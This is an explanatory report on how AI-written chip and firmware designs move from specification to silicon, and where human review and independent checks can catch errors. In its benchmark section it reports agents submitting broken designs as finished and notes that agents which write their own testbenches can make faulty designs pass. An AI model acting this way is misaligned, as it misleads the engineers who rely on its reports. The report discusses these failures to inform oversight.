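# Overseeing AI-generated hardware and firmware designs

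## How a chip design or firmware becomes a physical device

An integrated circuit, or chip, is an electronic circuit on a single piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Engineers now usually describe the circuit in a hardware description language (HDL), such as Verilog or VHDL, rather than draw it by hand. An HDL looks much like a programming language. A series of programs called electronic design automation (EDA) tools then turns the HDL text into a pattern that a factory can manufacture. In most electronic devices, the chips sit on circuit boards, which engineers design with similar tools. Most devices also contain firmware, which is software that controls the hardware directly.

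Chip designs and firmware begin as text and files, so AI systems can write them. *Design Conductor* (2026) presents an AI agent, a language model that plans its own work and runs tools, which designed a processor able to run Linux and produced a layout ready for the factory. It is better to catch a mistake in such a design before it is part of a car, an aircraft or a data centre, and the opportunities to do so depend on how hardware is made.

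### A motor cut-off, from specification to silicon

For example, if ice holds a car's electric window in place, the motor stalls and heats up, so a small circuit should cut its power after a time limit. The circuit's specification could read: "The motor runs while the driver holds the switch, for at most ten seconds. Releasing the switch resets the timer to zero."

An engineer, or an AI, then writes the register-transfer level (RTL) description, the usual source code of a chip. RTL describes a circuit as registers, which store bits, and the logic that moves data between them on each tick of a clock. With a clock that ticks 1,000 times a second, ten seconds is 10,000 ticks, and the whole cut-off fits in five lines of Verilog:

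```verilog
reg [13:0] count;
always @(posedge clk)
  if (!switch_held)        count <= 0;
  else if (count < 10000)  count <= count + 1;
assign motor_on = switch_held && (count < 10000);
```

The first line creates a 14-bit register called count. On each tick the circuit clears the count if nobody is holding the switch, and otherwise adds one until the count reaches 10,000. The last line lets the motor run only while someone holds the switch and the count is below 10,000.

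A fourteen-bit register can hold numbers up to 16,383. If the author makes it one bit too short, the code is still legal Verilog, but the count rolls over to zero after 8,191. It never reaches 10,000, so the motor never stops.

Engineers simulate the RTL before anything physical is made. They write a testbench, which is code that feeds inputs to the simulated design and checks its outputs. A testbench that holds the switch down for 11,000 ticks and reports an error if the motor is still on will expose the short register, but one that releases the switch after three seconds will miss it.

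Next, a synthesis tool converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and storage cells and the wires between them. The tool also removes logic that cannot affect any output. In the 13-bit version, the count is always below 10,000, so no output depends on it and the tool will normally delete the counter. This leaves, in effect, a wire from the switch to the motor. Engineers can then run an equivalence check, which tries to prove that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically. The check would pass, because the netlist behaves the same as the RTL.

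Placement gives every cell a position on the chip, and routing draws the wires. A last round of checks on the finished layout goes by the name of sign-off. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, list the main ones:

- static timing analysis, which establishes whether signals arrive in time for the next clock tick;
- design-rule checking, which establishes whether the factory can make these shapes;
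- layout-versus-schematic checking, which compares the drawn layout with the netlist;
- power- and signal-integrity analysis.

The chip without its counter can pass all of them, since none has anything to do with ten seconds.

Tape-out is the release of the layout to the factory, usually as a file in GDSII format. The factory uses the file to make photomasks, the stencils for printing each layer of the chip. After that, changing the circuit requires new masks and another manufacturing round. For the most advanced chips, a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, according to *Design Conductor*.

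Every manufactured chip then goes through a production test. The factory normally runs this test, using patterns supplied by the designer, to find manufacturing defects such as a wire stuck at one value. The test checks each chip against its own design, so a chip passes even if its design lacks the counter. The first power-up on a real board is the first chance to hold down a physical switch for more than ten seconds and watch the motor. If nobody tries this, the mistake will go unnoticed until a driver holds down the switch while the window is frozen.

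### Where FPGAs and firmware differ

A chip that comes out of this process is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), and its circuit is fixed. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a standard, premade chip of logic cells whose functions and connections the user can set. A design for an FPGA follows the same path through specification, RTL, simulation and synthesis. Placement and routing then fit the netlist onto the chip's existing cells and produce a bitstream, the file that configures the chip. This requires no masks or tape-out. An engineer who finds the missing counter while testing the device on the workbench can correct one number, rerun the tools and reload the chip. The mistake is easier to correct than in an ASIC, at least while the device is within reach, but no easier to notice.

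Firmware sets what the hardware leaves open. Rather than fixing the number 10,000 in the circuit, the chip could keep the limit in a register that a small processor fills at start-up. A line of firmware would then set the limit, and if a programmer typed 16,000 there, the motor would get sixteen seconds instead of ten, even if the circuit had no faults.

Usage of "firmware" varies. The European space standard for chips, ECSS's *ASIC, FPGA and IP Core engineering* (2023), avoids the word as "ambiguous and unnecessary" and warns readers not to confuse firmware with an FPGA's bitstream. The distinction is worth keeping because a bitstream sets up a circuit, while firmware is a program that runs on a processor.

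### Who approves each step

Approval rules differ by industry. Carmakers follow ISO 26262, and makers of aircraft electronics follow DO-254. The space standard is a convenient model because it sets out every approval separately. It comes from ECSS, a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry associations, and divides development into seven phases. The supplier does the work, and at the end of each phase the customer reviews the results against criteria fixed in advance. A successful review authorises the next phase. The supplier and customer must both agree to reopen a closed phase.

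| ECSS phase | The motor cut-off at this point | Main evidence the customer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A written ten-second requirement | Requirements specification, development plan, first verification and validation plans, risk assessment |
| Architecture definition | A plan of blocks: timer, switch input, motor output | Architecture report, final requirements specification |
| Design and verification | RTL that runs in simulation | Final verification plan, design report, verification report, the design files and testbenches |
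| Detailed design | A netlist | Reports on how the supplier generated and verified the netlist |
| Layout | A mask file (ASIC) or bitstream (FPGA) | Reports on how the supplier generated and verified the layout |
| Implementation | Manufactured or programmed chips | Production test report (ASIC) or programming test report (FPGA), the tested chips |
| Validation, qualification and acceptance | Chips at work in a realistic set-up | Results of the validation tests |

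The reviewers also go through the open issues and agree with the customer which risks to carry into the next phase. An ECSS rule that bears directly on AI requires different people to be responsible for design and verification, so the engineer in charge of an FPGA may take on either role but not both.

Projects outside the space industry have looser approval processes. OpenTitan, an open-source chip project, leaves the decision to a Technical Committee. The maintainer of a block proposes it for sign-off, and the committee reviews it or appoints people to do so. The reviewers reread the specification and the RTL for readability and consistency, review the test plan again, and confirm that every planned test is complete. They also check the waivers, which are decisions to accept a warning or gap that a tool reported. After sign-off the design is frozen, and if someone finds a bug, it returns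 to development.

OpenSecura's *Signoff Checklist*, a more detailed list of the project's criteria, asks for an RTL review by an independent designer. It also sets a target of 100% for coverage, a measure of how much of the design the tests have exercised. It asks each block's hardware designer to review how the low-level software that operates the block uses the hardware. It also asks for final approval of the list of storage cells that have disappeared from the design. In the 13-bit motor cut-off, that list would contain the whole counter, so a reviewer who knew what the circuit was for would quickly see that something was wrong, even though the equivalence check had found nothing.

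### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a design meets its specification. Validation means showing that a device built to that specification does what its users need. A motor cut-off with a 13-bit register fails verification. The correct 14-bit version passes every verification test but fails validation, because each press of the switch sets the timer back to zero. When the door is full of ice and the window does not move, the driver releases the switch and presses it again several times. Each press gives a hot motor another ten seconds, until it burns out.

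Chip engineers often distinguish verification from validation by when they happen instead. For ECSS, verification shows that the design is free of mistakes and follows its requirements, mostly before manufacture. Validation tests the finished chip in its intended system or a representative one. The two usages overlap, because a test in a real door is the most likely way to discover that the timer should never have restarted. Validation in this second sense also catches ordinary design errors. ECSS notes that it sometimes finds problems verification missed because the tools had limits or the tests did not cover everything.

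### Systematic and random faults

Safety engineers classify failures by cause. The safety standard IEC 61508 defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware (reproduced in Lundteigen and Rausand, *Failures and Failure Classification*). For example, a transistor in one car's motor cut-off might wear out after nine years while the cut-off in another car keeps working. Engineers usually also count a radiation upset, in which a stray particle flips a stored bit, as a random fault.

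A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design error. According to Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the official vocabulary of electrical engineering, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or a similar factor can eliminate it. Replacing a chip that has a design error with a new one of the same type therefore does not eliminate the failure.

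Random and systematic failures need different defences. Engineers can estimate how often random failures will occur, but they can't do this for systematic ones because nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them, according to an IEC 61508 note quoted in the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems*. Duplication helps against wear because, if one of two cut-offs in series fails, the other still stops the motor. But two 13-bit counters are no safer than one, because duplication does not help against a design error. Both copies would have the same faulty behaviour, as Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* points out.

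A mistake that an AI makes in a design is a systematic fault, because every device built from that design will have it. A language model's output varies by chance, so the same request may produce a correct register one time and a short one the next, but the factory receives one particular version. If that version has the short register and a carmaker builds a million doors from it, a million windows have no time limit. Failure statistics from earlier chips would not have predicted this.

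### Where a person stands between the AI and the device

In the conventional flow, engineers start the tools, read the reports and decide whether a result moves on to the next stage. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that when an AI agent hands over the work, its own report of success is not enough, and the receiving tool or engineer has to decide whether to accept the work. The commercial agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens still depend on conventional checks, according to *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026).

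In some research systems, people make very few of the decisions. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turned a written specification for a small processor into a layout that passed physical sign-off, with no human intervention after the start. One of the system's four component agents works out the acceptance criteria from the specification and also runs the checking tools. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), which concerns analog circuits, a human sets the specification, the acceptance criteria and limits such as chip area. A supervising agent checks what the design agents deliver and refers problems at milestones to the human, who otherwise stays out of the design loop. In *ChipOmni*, "sign-off" means that the tools' checks passed, whereas at OpenTitan it means that a committee has agreed.

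For the motor cut-off, much depends on which steps people still review. From synthesis onwards, most automatic checks compare the circuit with its previous description or with the factory's rules, so a register that is too short would pass them and be built into the chip. Tests and reviews of the RTL compare the circuit with the ten seconds in the specification, as does any rerun of those tests on the netlist. The next such comparison comes when the chip already exists. Only a reader of the specification or a test in a real door is likely to show whether ten seconds per press is a sensible limit. Oversight of any AI-written design depends on which of these steps place a person, or a check independent of the AI, between the AI's output and the physical world.

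## What AI now designs and how reliable the results are

At the end of 2026, most chip teams appear to use AI for some of their work, and a few research systems can take a processor from a written specification to a finished layout. How far anyone can trust an AI-generated design depends on how it has been checked. Many designs have only passed tests in simulation. Some have gone to a factory, which means their layouts met the factory's rules. For a few, engineers have measured the finished device in operation.

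### How many engineers use AI

Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, and the Wilson Research Group regularly survey engineers about how they verify chip designs. In 2026 they published figures on AI for the first time. According to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of the 604 survey participants use AI beyond evaluations and pilot projects, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated across their verification work.

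The survey used a broad definition of AI that included established machine-learning methods and optimization techniques as well as newer generative systems. An engineer whose simulator uses a statistical method to choose which tests to rerun could therefore count as an AI user without ever using a language model to write Verilog. The survey also covered verification rather than design, so the 82.8% is not the share of teams that let AI write hardware.

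Participants use AI mainly to find the causes of failures, to generate testbenches and tests, and to model and analyse coverage. AI therefore already writes some of the code that engineers use to judge designs, including designs that people wrote. The main obstacles they named were connecting AI to their existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust or explainability; cost was not among them. Siemens sells AI tools for this work, so it has an interest in a high adoption figure but not in the 9.0%. This makes the gap between the two numbers more believable than either number alone.

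### The agents that EDA companies sell

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the largest suppliers of EDA tools, all now offer AI agents. Downing found in September 2026 that the three companies largely build on Nvidia's technology and mean different things by "autonomous". One of the newest products is Synopsys's Autopilot, which consists of seven specialized agents that work alongside a customer's own models, data and agents (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Synopsys planned to make it generally available by the end of 2026, so customers have had little time to build a record of finished chips with it.

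All of these products still rely on older tools to check whether a design passes. An agent writing the motor cut-off could draft the RTL and a testbench, run a simulator, read the error messages and revise its code until there were none. The pass or fail result would still come from the simulator, which gives the same result every time for the same files, and later from the usual timing and equivalence checks.

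But an agent that writes the testbench influences what the simulator checks. If its test releases the switch too early, a chip with no counter will pass.

### How often agents get a large design right

*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably agents write large RTL designs. The agents had to build circuits that run a decoder, a language model that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder reads a token, scores every possible next token, and stores values it will need later.

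The stored values are the hard part because a wrong one, like the count in the motor cut-off, may have no visible effect for a while. For example, a circuit might save a result before the next block has accepted it, then save the same result again if that block is busy for a few clock cycles. Wang and colleagues built a small decoder with this defect. Its stored values went wrong at the second transaction (a completed exchange of an input for a result), its scores at the fifth, and its chosen token only at the sixth. A short test that checks only the chosen tokens would pass this design.

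Four agents, built on Sol 5.6, Astra 6, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, made 9,136 attempts. The main track had twelve tasks based on seven decoders from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. In half the tasks, the agent received a working accelerator and adapted it to a new decoder. In the other half, it received only interfaces, arithmetic components and supporting files, and had to write the decoder. The reference designs for these tasks run from 6,843 to 31,884 lines of RTL.

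Agents could run simulation and synthesis and try their designs against a set of public tests, within limits on time, tool use and output. One full round of checks and synthesis on a mid-sized reference design takes 162 minutes, so an agent with twelve hours could fit in fewer than five. When an agent submitted a design, the researchers froze it and accepted it only if it met all of these conditions:

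- the agent had left protected files alone;
- the design passed the public tests again;
- it passed hidden tests with new data, resets in the middle of use, and memory that responds late;
- it went through synthesis;
- on all but the two smallest tasks, a simplified version of its controller passed a set of safety checks.

The public and hidden tests compared the outputs and stored values with a golden reference, a trusted program that defines the correct value of every bit.

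By this standard, the researchers accepted 61.2% of Sol 5.6's attempts, 55.9% of Opus 5.5's, 49.8% of Astra 6's and 48.3% of Fable 5.1's. About 26% of all attempts hit a limit before the agent submitted anything and were counted as failures. The type of task made more difference than the choice of agent.

| Task | Attempts accepted |
|---|---|
| Small decoder, one step, written from interfaces | 80.5% |
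| Small decoder, eight steps, written from interfaces | 71.1% |
| Full-size decoders, 32 steps, adapted from a working design | 47.7% to 78.9%, depending on the decoder |
| Full-size decoders, 32 steps, written from interfaces | 26.0% to 39.5%, depending on the decoder |

Chance also affects whether an agent succeeds. In a separate experiment, each agent tried the same sixteen task instances three times. In 26 of the 64 combinations of agent and instance, the three attempts did not all have the same outcome. One successful design therefore gives little assurance about the next, even from the same agent with the same instructions.

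Agents made all the attempts, so the figures do not show how human engineers would have done under the same limits. A failed attempt is also not dangerous in itself, and an agent that fails half the time can still be useful if the tests reliably detect the failures.

### How many errors the tests missed

The public tests missed many defective designs. On the main track, 148 designs passed every public test but failed final acceptance. Wang and colleagues also tried the tests on 48 designs with known defects. The public tests rejected only three of them, while the complete set of checks rejected 43 and missed five.

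They then retested 69 designs that they had already accepted, for three of the full-size decoders, under new conditions. Each design was run on 32 new token sequences, and 45 designs failed at least once within 32 steps, the length the original tests covered. Of the 2,208 runs in total, 85 failed. Most of the faulty designs therefore worked most of the time, which makes such faults hard to find.

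Only nine of the 85 failures came from new text alone. The others followed events that are ordinary in a working device: a late response from memory (29), a reset in the middle of use (28), or a start with values already in the decoder's store (19). In 17 of the 85 cases, only the stored values were wrong and the outputs were still correct after 32 steps, so a tester checking outputs for that long would have missed the fault. The researchers chose conditions that put stress on stored values, so the 4% of sequences that failed does not predict how often a real device would fail. But each fault is systematic, so every copy of the chip would have it.

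The agents also succeeded more often when a failed test gave them more information, which the researchers varied on three of the tasks. When agents learned only that an output was wrong, the researchers accepted 144 of 384 attempts. That number rose to 208 when agents also learned that some stored value was wrong, and to 295 when they learned which stored value went wrong first. This last detail also cut the average working time per accepted design from 13.4 hours to 6.5. A company can therefore get much more reliable designs from the same models by giving its agents better debugging tools.

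On a second track, agents started from a correct design and tried to make it at least 5% faster with at most 2% more circuitry. They succeeded in 569 of 1,536 attempts. In 571 attempts, the agent ended with a design that no longer worked correctly. In 377 of those, the agent ran out of time or another resource, and a company could go back to the original. In the other 194, the agent submitted the broken design as finished work. An engineer who asks an agent for a small improvement to a proven block would therefore be wise to repeat all of the block's tests, not just the speed tests.

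### Designs sent for manufacture

Language models have helped make real chips for several years. Chip-Chat, a 2023 project, took a design from a conversation with a language model to fabricated silicon. More people can now do this, and the AI does more of the work.

*From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Hardware Design League, a student competition run from the University of Arizona. The 2026 round had 604 participants in 108 teams, and more than two thirds of the participants had no experience with Verilog. Each team started from the same small processor, based on the open instruction set RISC-V, and added its own block.

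The rules required teams to produce the hardware by prompting a language model and to hand in the prompts. Students could correct the code by hand if they documented it. The work went through four phases of about a month each:

1. working RTL, a testbench and a first synthesis;
2. improvements to speed, power and area;
3. a security review;
4. layout, ending with design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks.

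Teams had to meet the criteria for each phase before going on to the next. Twenty-two teams, about a fifth, finished all four phases.

Eleven designs passed sign-off and went to a factory. Only two were the winning student designs: a controller with error checking for a common serial connection, and an accelerator for AES-128 encryption. Mentors and professional engineers finalized the other nine. Neither winning design had violations in either layout check, but as with the motor cut-off, clean layout checks do not show that a circuit works as intended. The evidence that these two do comes from simulation. Mirfasihi and colleagues give no measurements from finished chips, and the speed and power figures for the two designs are estimates from the layout.

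In their view, the language model did not design a correct chip autonomously. Students used it to write and revise RTL, and the tools determined whether each revision was acceptable. The competition had no group that worked without AI, and the prompt records cannot rule out that someone wrote extra code by hand. The designs are also small, with 2,392 and 6,492 standard cells.

The research agents in *Design Conductor* and *ChipOmni* worked much more autonomously than anything in the league, but their published results end with a layout, not a working chip. Build-A-Chip-Bench, a test that the company ChipAgents published in October 2026, also ends with a layout. According to Wang and colleagues, agents start from a description of the computing work and produce a chip layout, which is scored on power, performance and area.

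Two projects from 2026 include checks on AI-made designs for circuit boards and other electronics. EEBench scores electrical designs on simulation results and cost. EDASYTH is a workflow that combines a language model with a circuit simulator and KiCad, a program for drawing circuit boards, and it checks the design each time it is converted from one form to another. Neither project's checks replace measurements on a finished board.

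### Devices measured at work

An FPGA is the quickest way to get an AI-written circuit into a physical device. Wang and colleagues put several of their designs on an FPGA board. One was the reference design for a decoder with four billion parameters, written by a model outside the main comparison and then changed by people in 70 lines. It produced 0.797 tokens per second on the board, against an expected 0.800. They also measured the power use of eight designs by the four main agents and three reference designs, and every result was between 0.6% below and 3.5% above the estimate. These measurements show that AI-written designs can run on real hardware much as the tools predict, though a power measurement does not show that every output was correct.

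The best-documented case for an ASIC is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which is designed for inference, the running of trained language models. When OpenAI (2026) and Broadcom announced it in June, samples were already running in the laboratory at the speed and power planned for production. OpenAI did the core design, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom contributed silicon implementation and networking, and Celestica worked on boards and racks.

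Outside analysts Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that they visited OpenAI's laboratories and ran their own benchmark on the chip. On several openly available models, Jalapeño did better than every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. This is good evidence that the chip works, but much weaker evidence of how well AI designs chips, because the analysts measured the chip and not the process used to design it.

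Most of the information on that question comes from OpenAI. In June the company wrote only that its models had helped to "accelerate parts of the design and optimization process", and Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, noted how few details the companies gave. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), published in August, reports that AI helped the team explore possible implementations and get through rounds of design, measurement and verification faster. AI also helped optimize the arithmetic circuits, so that more computing power fitted on the chip. In November, OpenAI added that its models had improved existing RISC-V processors and that it was applying the same approach to hardware from AMD.

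Arithmetic circuits are a sensible place to use AI because engineers have a clear standard for judging the results. A faster adder, for example, must give exactly the same sums as the old one. But neither the June nor the August announcement gives the share of the RTL that AI wrote, or the number of AI mistakes that engineers caught before tape-out. Jalapeño therefore shows that a team can use AI on an advanced chip and still get a working product, but not how reliable the AI's own designs were.

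The project's speed is also hard to credit to AI alone. OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out and believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance ASIC. It partly credits Broadcom's experience and close work between its hardware and software teams. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, starting from the first hiring for the team.

OpenAI's Jalapeno chip taped out in late 2025, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Any AI help with the circuit itself therefore came from models that were about a year old by the end of 2026, and OpenAI confirms that it used earlier generations of its models for this work. Evidence from finished chips will usually be out of date, because manufacturing and testing take months and newer models are released in the meantime. Benchmarks such as AIChipBench can test newer models,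 but mostly on designs that nobody has manufactured.

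## Which hardware errors can be undone, and at what cost

A software company can often fix a mistake cheaply by sending out a patch over the internet. Hardware mistakes are harder to fix, and according to *Qihe* (2026), which presents a tool for finding bugs in Verilog, the cost of correcting a hardware bug can grow exponentially if it is found late. Chipmakers still correct most of their mistakes, at costs ranging from an hour's work to hundreds of millions of dollars.

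After an error, people may need to correct the design, the devices built from it, and the effects of what those devices have done. An error is strictly irreversible if no amount of time or money could restore the situation that would have existed without it. Other errors are more or less reversible depending on how much time and money it takes to correct them. With the 13-bit motor cut-off, an engineer can widen the register in the design in seconds, and a carmaker can replace the chip in a million doors at great expense, but nobody can undo a burn that a driver suffered from an overheated motor.

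### What a correction costs at each stage

A chip has its transistors at the bottom and layers of metal wiring above them. In *The EDA Primer*, Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) put the number of wiring layers at anywhere from about 10 in a cheap phone chip to 19 in a fast AI processor. A 5-nanometre design needs a dozen or so photomasks for the most advanced printing machines and a few dozen more for older machines, according to SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum*.

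Engineers call each manufactured version of a chip a stepping, and the first is usually A0. If a correction changes only some of the wiring, the next version is A1, and the factory needs new masks only for the layers that changed. It may be able to add the new wiring to wafers that already have their transistors. A larger correction leads to B0, for which engineers repeat every step from design through verification and the factory usually needs a complete set of new masks.

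The price of a mask set depends heavily on the manufacturing process. An undated University of Cambridge course page lists a set for the older 45-nanometre process at $3 million, while Wong and colleagues put an advanced set at tens of millions. A February 2025 Reuters report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year*, gives a longer wait than Wong and colleagues do, perhaps partly because the two estimates count different steps.

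| Where the error comes to light | What has to change | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tape-out | The RTL or layout, with repeat checks | Hours to many weeks | Engineers' time |
| In an FPGA within reach | The bitstream | Hours or days, plus any new approval | Engineers' time |
| In an ASIC, when new wiring is enough | Masks for some metal layers | Three to five weeks for Intel in 2011 | Part of a mask set |
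| In an ASIC that needs a full respin | Usually every mask | After the redesign, 8 to 12 weeks to first chips by Wong and colleagues' estimate, or about six months to a finished chip by OODA Loop's | $3 million to tens of millions for masks, plus the engineering |
| In devices already sold | The devices, or the boards inside them | About three months to full supply for Intel in 2011 | $733 million for Intel in 2011 |
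| After it has caused lasting harm | Nothing can reverse it | None | Compensation at most |

Two of these rows need qualifying. Reloading an FPGA is cheap, but Sigasi, which sells HDL coding tools, points out that in aerospace and other regulated markets a correction can trigger new validation, new paperwork and delays. The masks may be the smaller part of a respin's cost. Wong and colleagues write that a three-month delay in the AI processor market costs billions of dollars.

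### Most chips go through several versions

First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough for production. In 2026, 5% of survey participants who worked on ASICs and similar chips reported it, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). There were 320 such participants, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), so 5% is about 16 people. The vast majority reported several manufacturing rounds before production.

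Errors in silicon can be corrected, and very few of these companies would have a chip to sell if they couldn't be. Many of the companies expect to make corrections, so their first silicon is partly a very expensive test. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, and companies that build advanced chips for their own use budget for a respin.

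The fall from 14.4% to 5% came as AI was spreading through chip design, but the study gives no good reason to blame AI-written RTL for it, or to conclude that AI has made verification better. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who presents the study, warns against settling on any single cause, such as a shortage of engineers, poor methods, tight schedules or larger designs. Logic errors still cause many respins, but participants also reported problems with firmware, power, timing, safety and security. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* adds that a product can fail when its parts work together, even if every block is correct and every planned test is complete.

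Comparisons with earlier years are even less reliable. Foster told Semiconductor Engineering that the success rate was historically around 30%, then fell to 24% and later to 14%. Part of that decline may come from asking different people, because the study recruited participants from industry lists until 2022 and through a sample provider from 2024, according to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*. The figures for 2024 and 2026 should be easier to compare, although many participants skipped some of the 2024 questions. However, Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) contradicts the methodology document by describing a 2024 sample drawn from industry lists. If the report is right, the recruitment method changed between 2024 and 2026, and the latest drop is less certain too.

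FPGAs are the easiest hardware to correct, yet errors in them often reach the field. In 2024, 87% of FPGA projects let at least one non-trivial bug escape into production, according to Verification Academy's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024). Escapes had risen further by 2026. Teams may test less because they know they can reload the chip, though the survey does not establish this. The 87% is not comparable with the 5%, because it measures how many projects had bugs reach production, while the 5% is based on manufacturing rounds before release.

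Nvidia corrected its Blackwell processor just before volume production, losing time and having to change a mask but keeping the product. In August 2024 The Information, citing two unidentified people involved in producing the chip, reported that design flaws would delay it by three months or more (Wong, 2024). Later that month Nvidia confirmed that it had changed a mask to improve the yield, the share of chips that come out of the factory working, but kept to its plan to ship before the end of the year (Fortune, 2024). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the chip had worked but that a design flaw had kept the yield low, and that Nvidia was entirely to blame (Shibu, 2024).

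### Intel's Cougar Point

In 2011, an error in an Intel support chip code-named Cougar Point came to light only after the chips had left the factory. The chip was sold with Intel's new Sandy Bridge processors and connected disks and DVD drives to the computer through six ports, two fast and four slower.

*The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* (Shimpi, 2011), which draws on a conversation with Intel's Steve Smith, traces the fault to a single transistor in the clock circuit of the slower ports. The transistor was left over from an earlier design and had no use in this one, but it received too high a voltage. Current leaked through it, and the leak could grow over time and eventually stop the ports from working. The problem first appeared in the B stepping, the only version of the chip that Intel shipped to customers. A new version of a chip can therefore introduce errors as well as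 fix them.

The chip passed Intel's own tests and those of the computer makers, according to The Register's *Intel shakes off $1bn chipset flaw* (2011). Computers containing it began shipping on 9 January. One computer maker then tested the chip harder and saw high error rates on the slower ports. Extra heat and voltage speed up this kind of ageing, so a laboratory can find in days a fault that might take years to appear in normal use. Intel's engineers confirmed the fault in the last week of January and spent a few days working out how it would affect users. They estimated that about 5% of laptops in normal use would have a failure within three years, and up to three times that share of laptops that ran hot or were heavily used.

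Every copy had the badly connected transistor, so the fault was systematic. To a customer it would have looked like random wear, since only some laptops would lose a port.

On 31 January Intel stopped shipments and announced the error. Engineers made a simple fix by cutting off the voltage to the unused transistor. This changed only the upper metal layers, so the factory could apply the fix to many chips already in production. Intel first promised corrected chips for late February, but a week later Intel (2011) moved the date up to mid-February. It also resumed sales of the faulty version because computer makers had asked for it, but sold only to those who had committed to using it in machines that the fault did not affect. A laptop with two drives, for example, could connect both to the fast ports.

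Almost all the expense came from the copies already made. Intel had shipped nearly eight million chips. Only a little over 100,000 had reached customers, but manufacturers had soldered most of the rest to motherboards, and Intel had to pay for the boards as well. Intel's 2011 annual report put the total cost of repair and replacement at $733 million, well above the roughly $475 million that Tom's Hardware gives for the Pentium division bug of the 1990s. The 2011 total works out to about $92 per chip shipped, close to the price of a whole motherboard at the time. Intel had also warned of $300 million in lost revenue for the quarter. It could absorb all this with a net profit of $12.9 billion in 2011, but a start-up with one product probably could not.

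### Errors that nobody can undo

Even the Cougar Point fault was reversible by the strict definition. According to Intel, it did not corrupt data, and a new motherboard put the customer back where they would have been without the fault, apart from the inconvenience.

An error is irreversible if it has already caused harm that cannot be repaired, such as an injury, a fire, the loss of the only copy of some data, or the leak of a secret. It is also irreversible if it is in a device that nobody can reach or update, such as a satellite in orbit, and the device cannot do its job without the faulty part. A company cannot recover lost time either, and if a competitor takes its market while it corrects a chip, the corrected chip may come too late to help.

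An error can do permanent harm whether it is in hardware or software. A line of firmware that lets a motor run too long causes the same burn as a missing counter in the hardware, and patching it the next day does not heal anyone. How strictly to check an AI's work should therefore depend more on what the device controls, and how long it can do damage before somebody notices, than on whether the AI wrote Verilog or C. A faulty video chip and a faulty brake controller might cost the same to respin, but the brake controller can injure people before it is replaced.

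### How to design for later correction

Engineers can make errors cheaper to correct by preparing for them before tape-out, but every method has a cost and none works for every error.

**Prototyping on FPGAs.** A team can load an ASIC's RTL onto a large array of FPGAs, called an emulator, and run it before any masks exist. Wong and colleagues give a typical speed of 50 million clock cycles a second, about a thousand times faster than simulation. Ten seconds of operation on a one-gigahertz chip is ten billion cycles, which would take a little over three minutes on such an emulator and more than two days in simulation. Programmers can therefore boot Linux and test firmware months before the chip arrives. The team pays for the machines and for the work of fitting the design onto them. The emulator reproduces the chip's logic but not its silicon, so it would not have revealed Cougar Point's leaking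 transistor or Blackwell's low yield.

**Spare gates.** Designers can scatter unused cells across the layout. If they later find a logic error, they can wire some of them in by changing only the metal masks. They can first test the repair on a finished chip, using a focused ion beam to cut or add wires. The spares take up area, and the repair works only if enough of the right cells are close to the fault. In the 13-bit motor cut-off, synthesis has deleted the whole counter, so the repair would need fourteen storage cells and the logic to count and compare, which is a lot to find among the spares of such a small circuit.

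**Patchable microcode.** Many processors carry out their more complicated instructions by running microcode, small programs inside the chip. If the chip has rewritable memory for corrections, the maker can issue new microcode that the computer loads when it starts. The memory takes up chip area, the patch may slow down the corrected instruction, and the update mechanism needs protection against attackers who try to install their own microcode. A patch cannot repair a circuit that works without microcode or a transistor that wears out. Workarounds in other software have similar limits. When AMD's Barcelona processor had an error that could halt the machine, an operating system patch and start-up firmware updates got around it, but the chip still arrived six months late, according to The Register.

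**Features that can be switched off.** A designer can add a setting that disables a risky feature, such as a new way to speed up memory access, and uses a simpler one instead. Customers then lose some speed but keep a working chip. Manufacturers already handle some physical defects similarly, by disabling a faulty processor core and selling the chip at a lower price. These settings add verification work because the chip has to be correct with the feature on or off. The method fails when there is no acceptable fallback. For example, if the cut-off that protects a car's window motor is faulty, disabling the cut-off leaves the motor unprotected, while disabling the motor means the window won't open.

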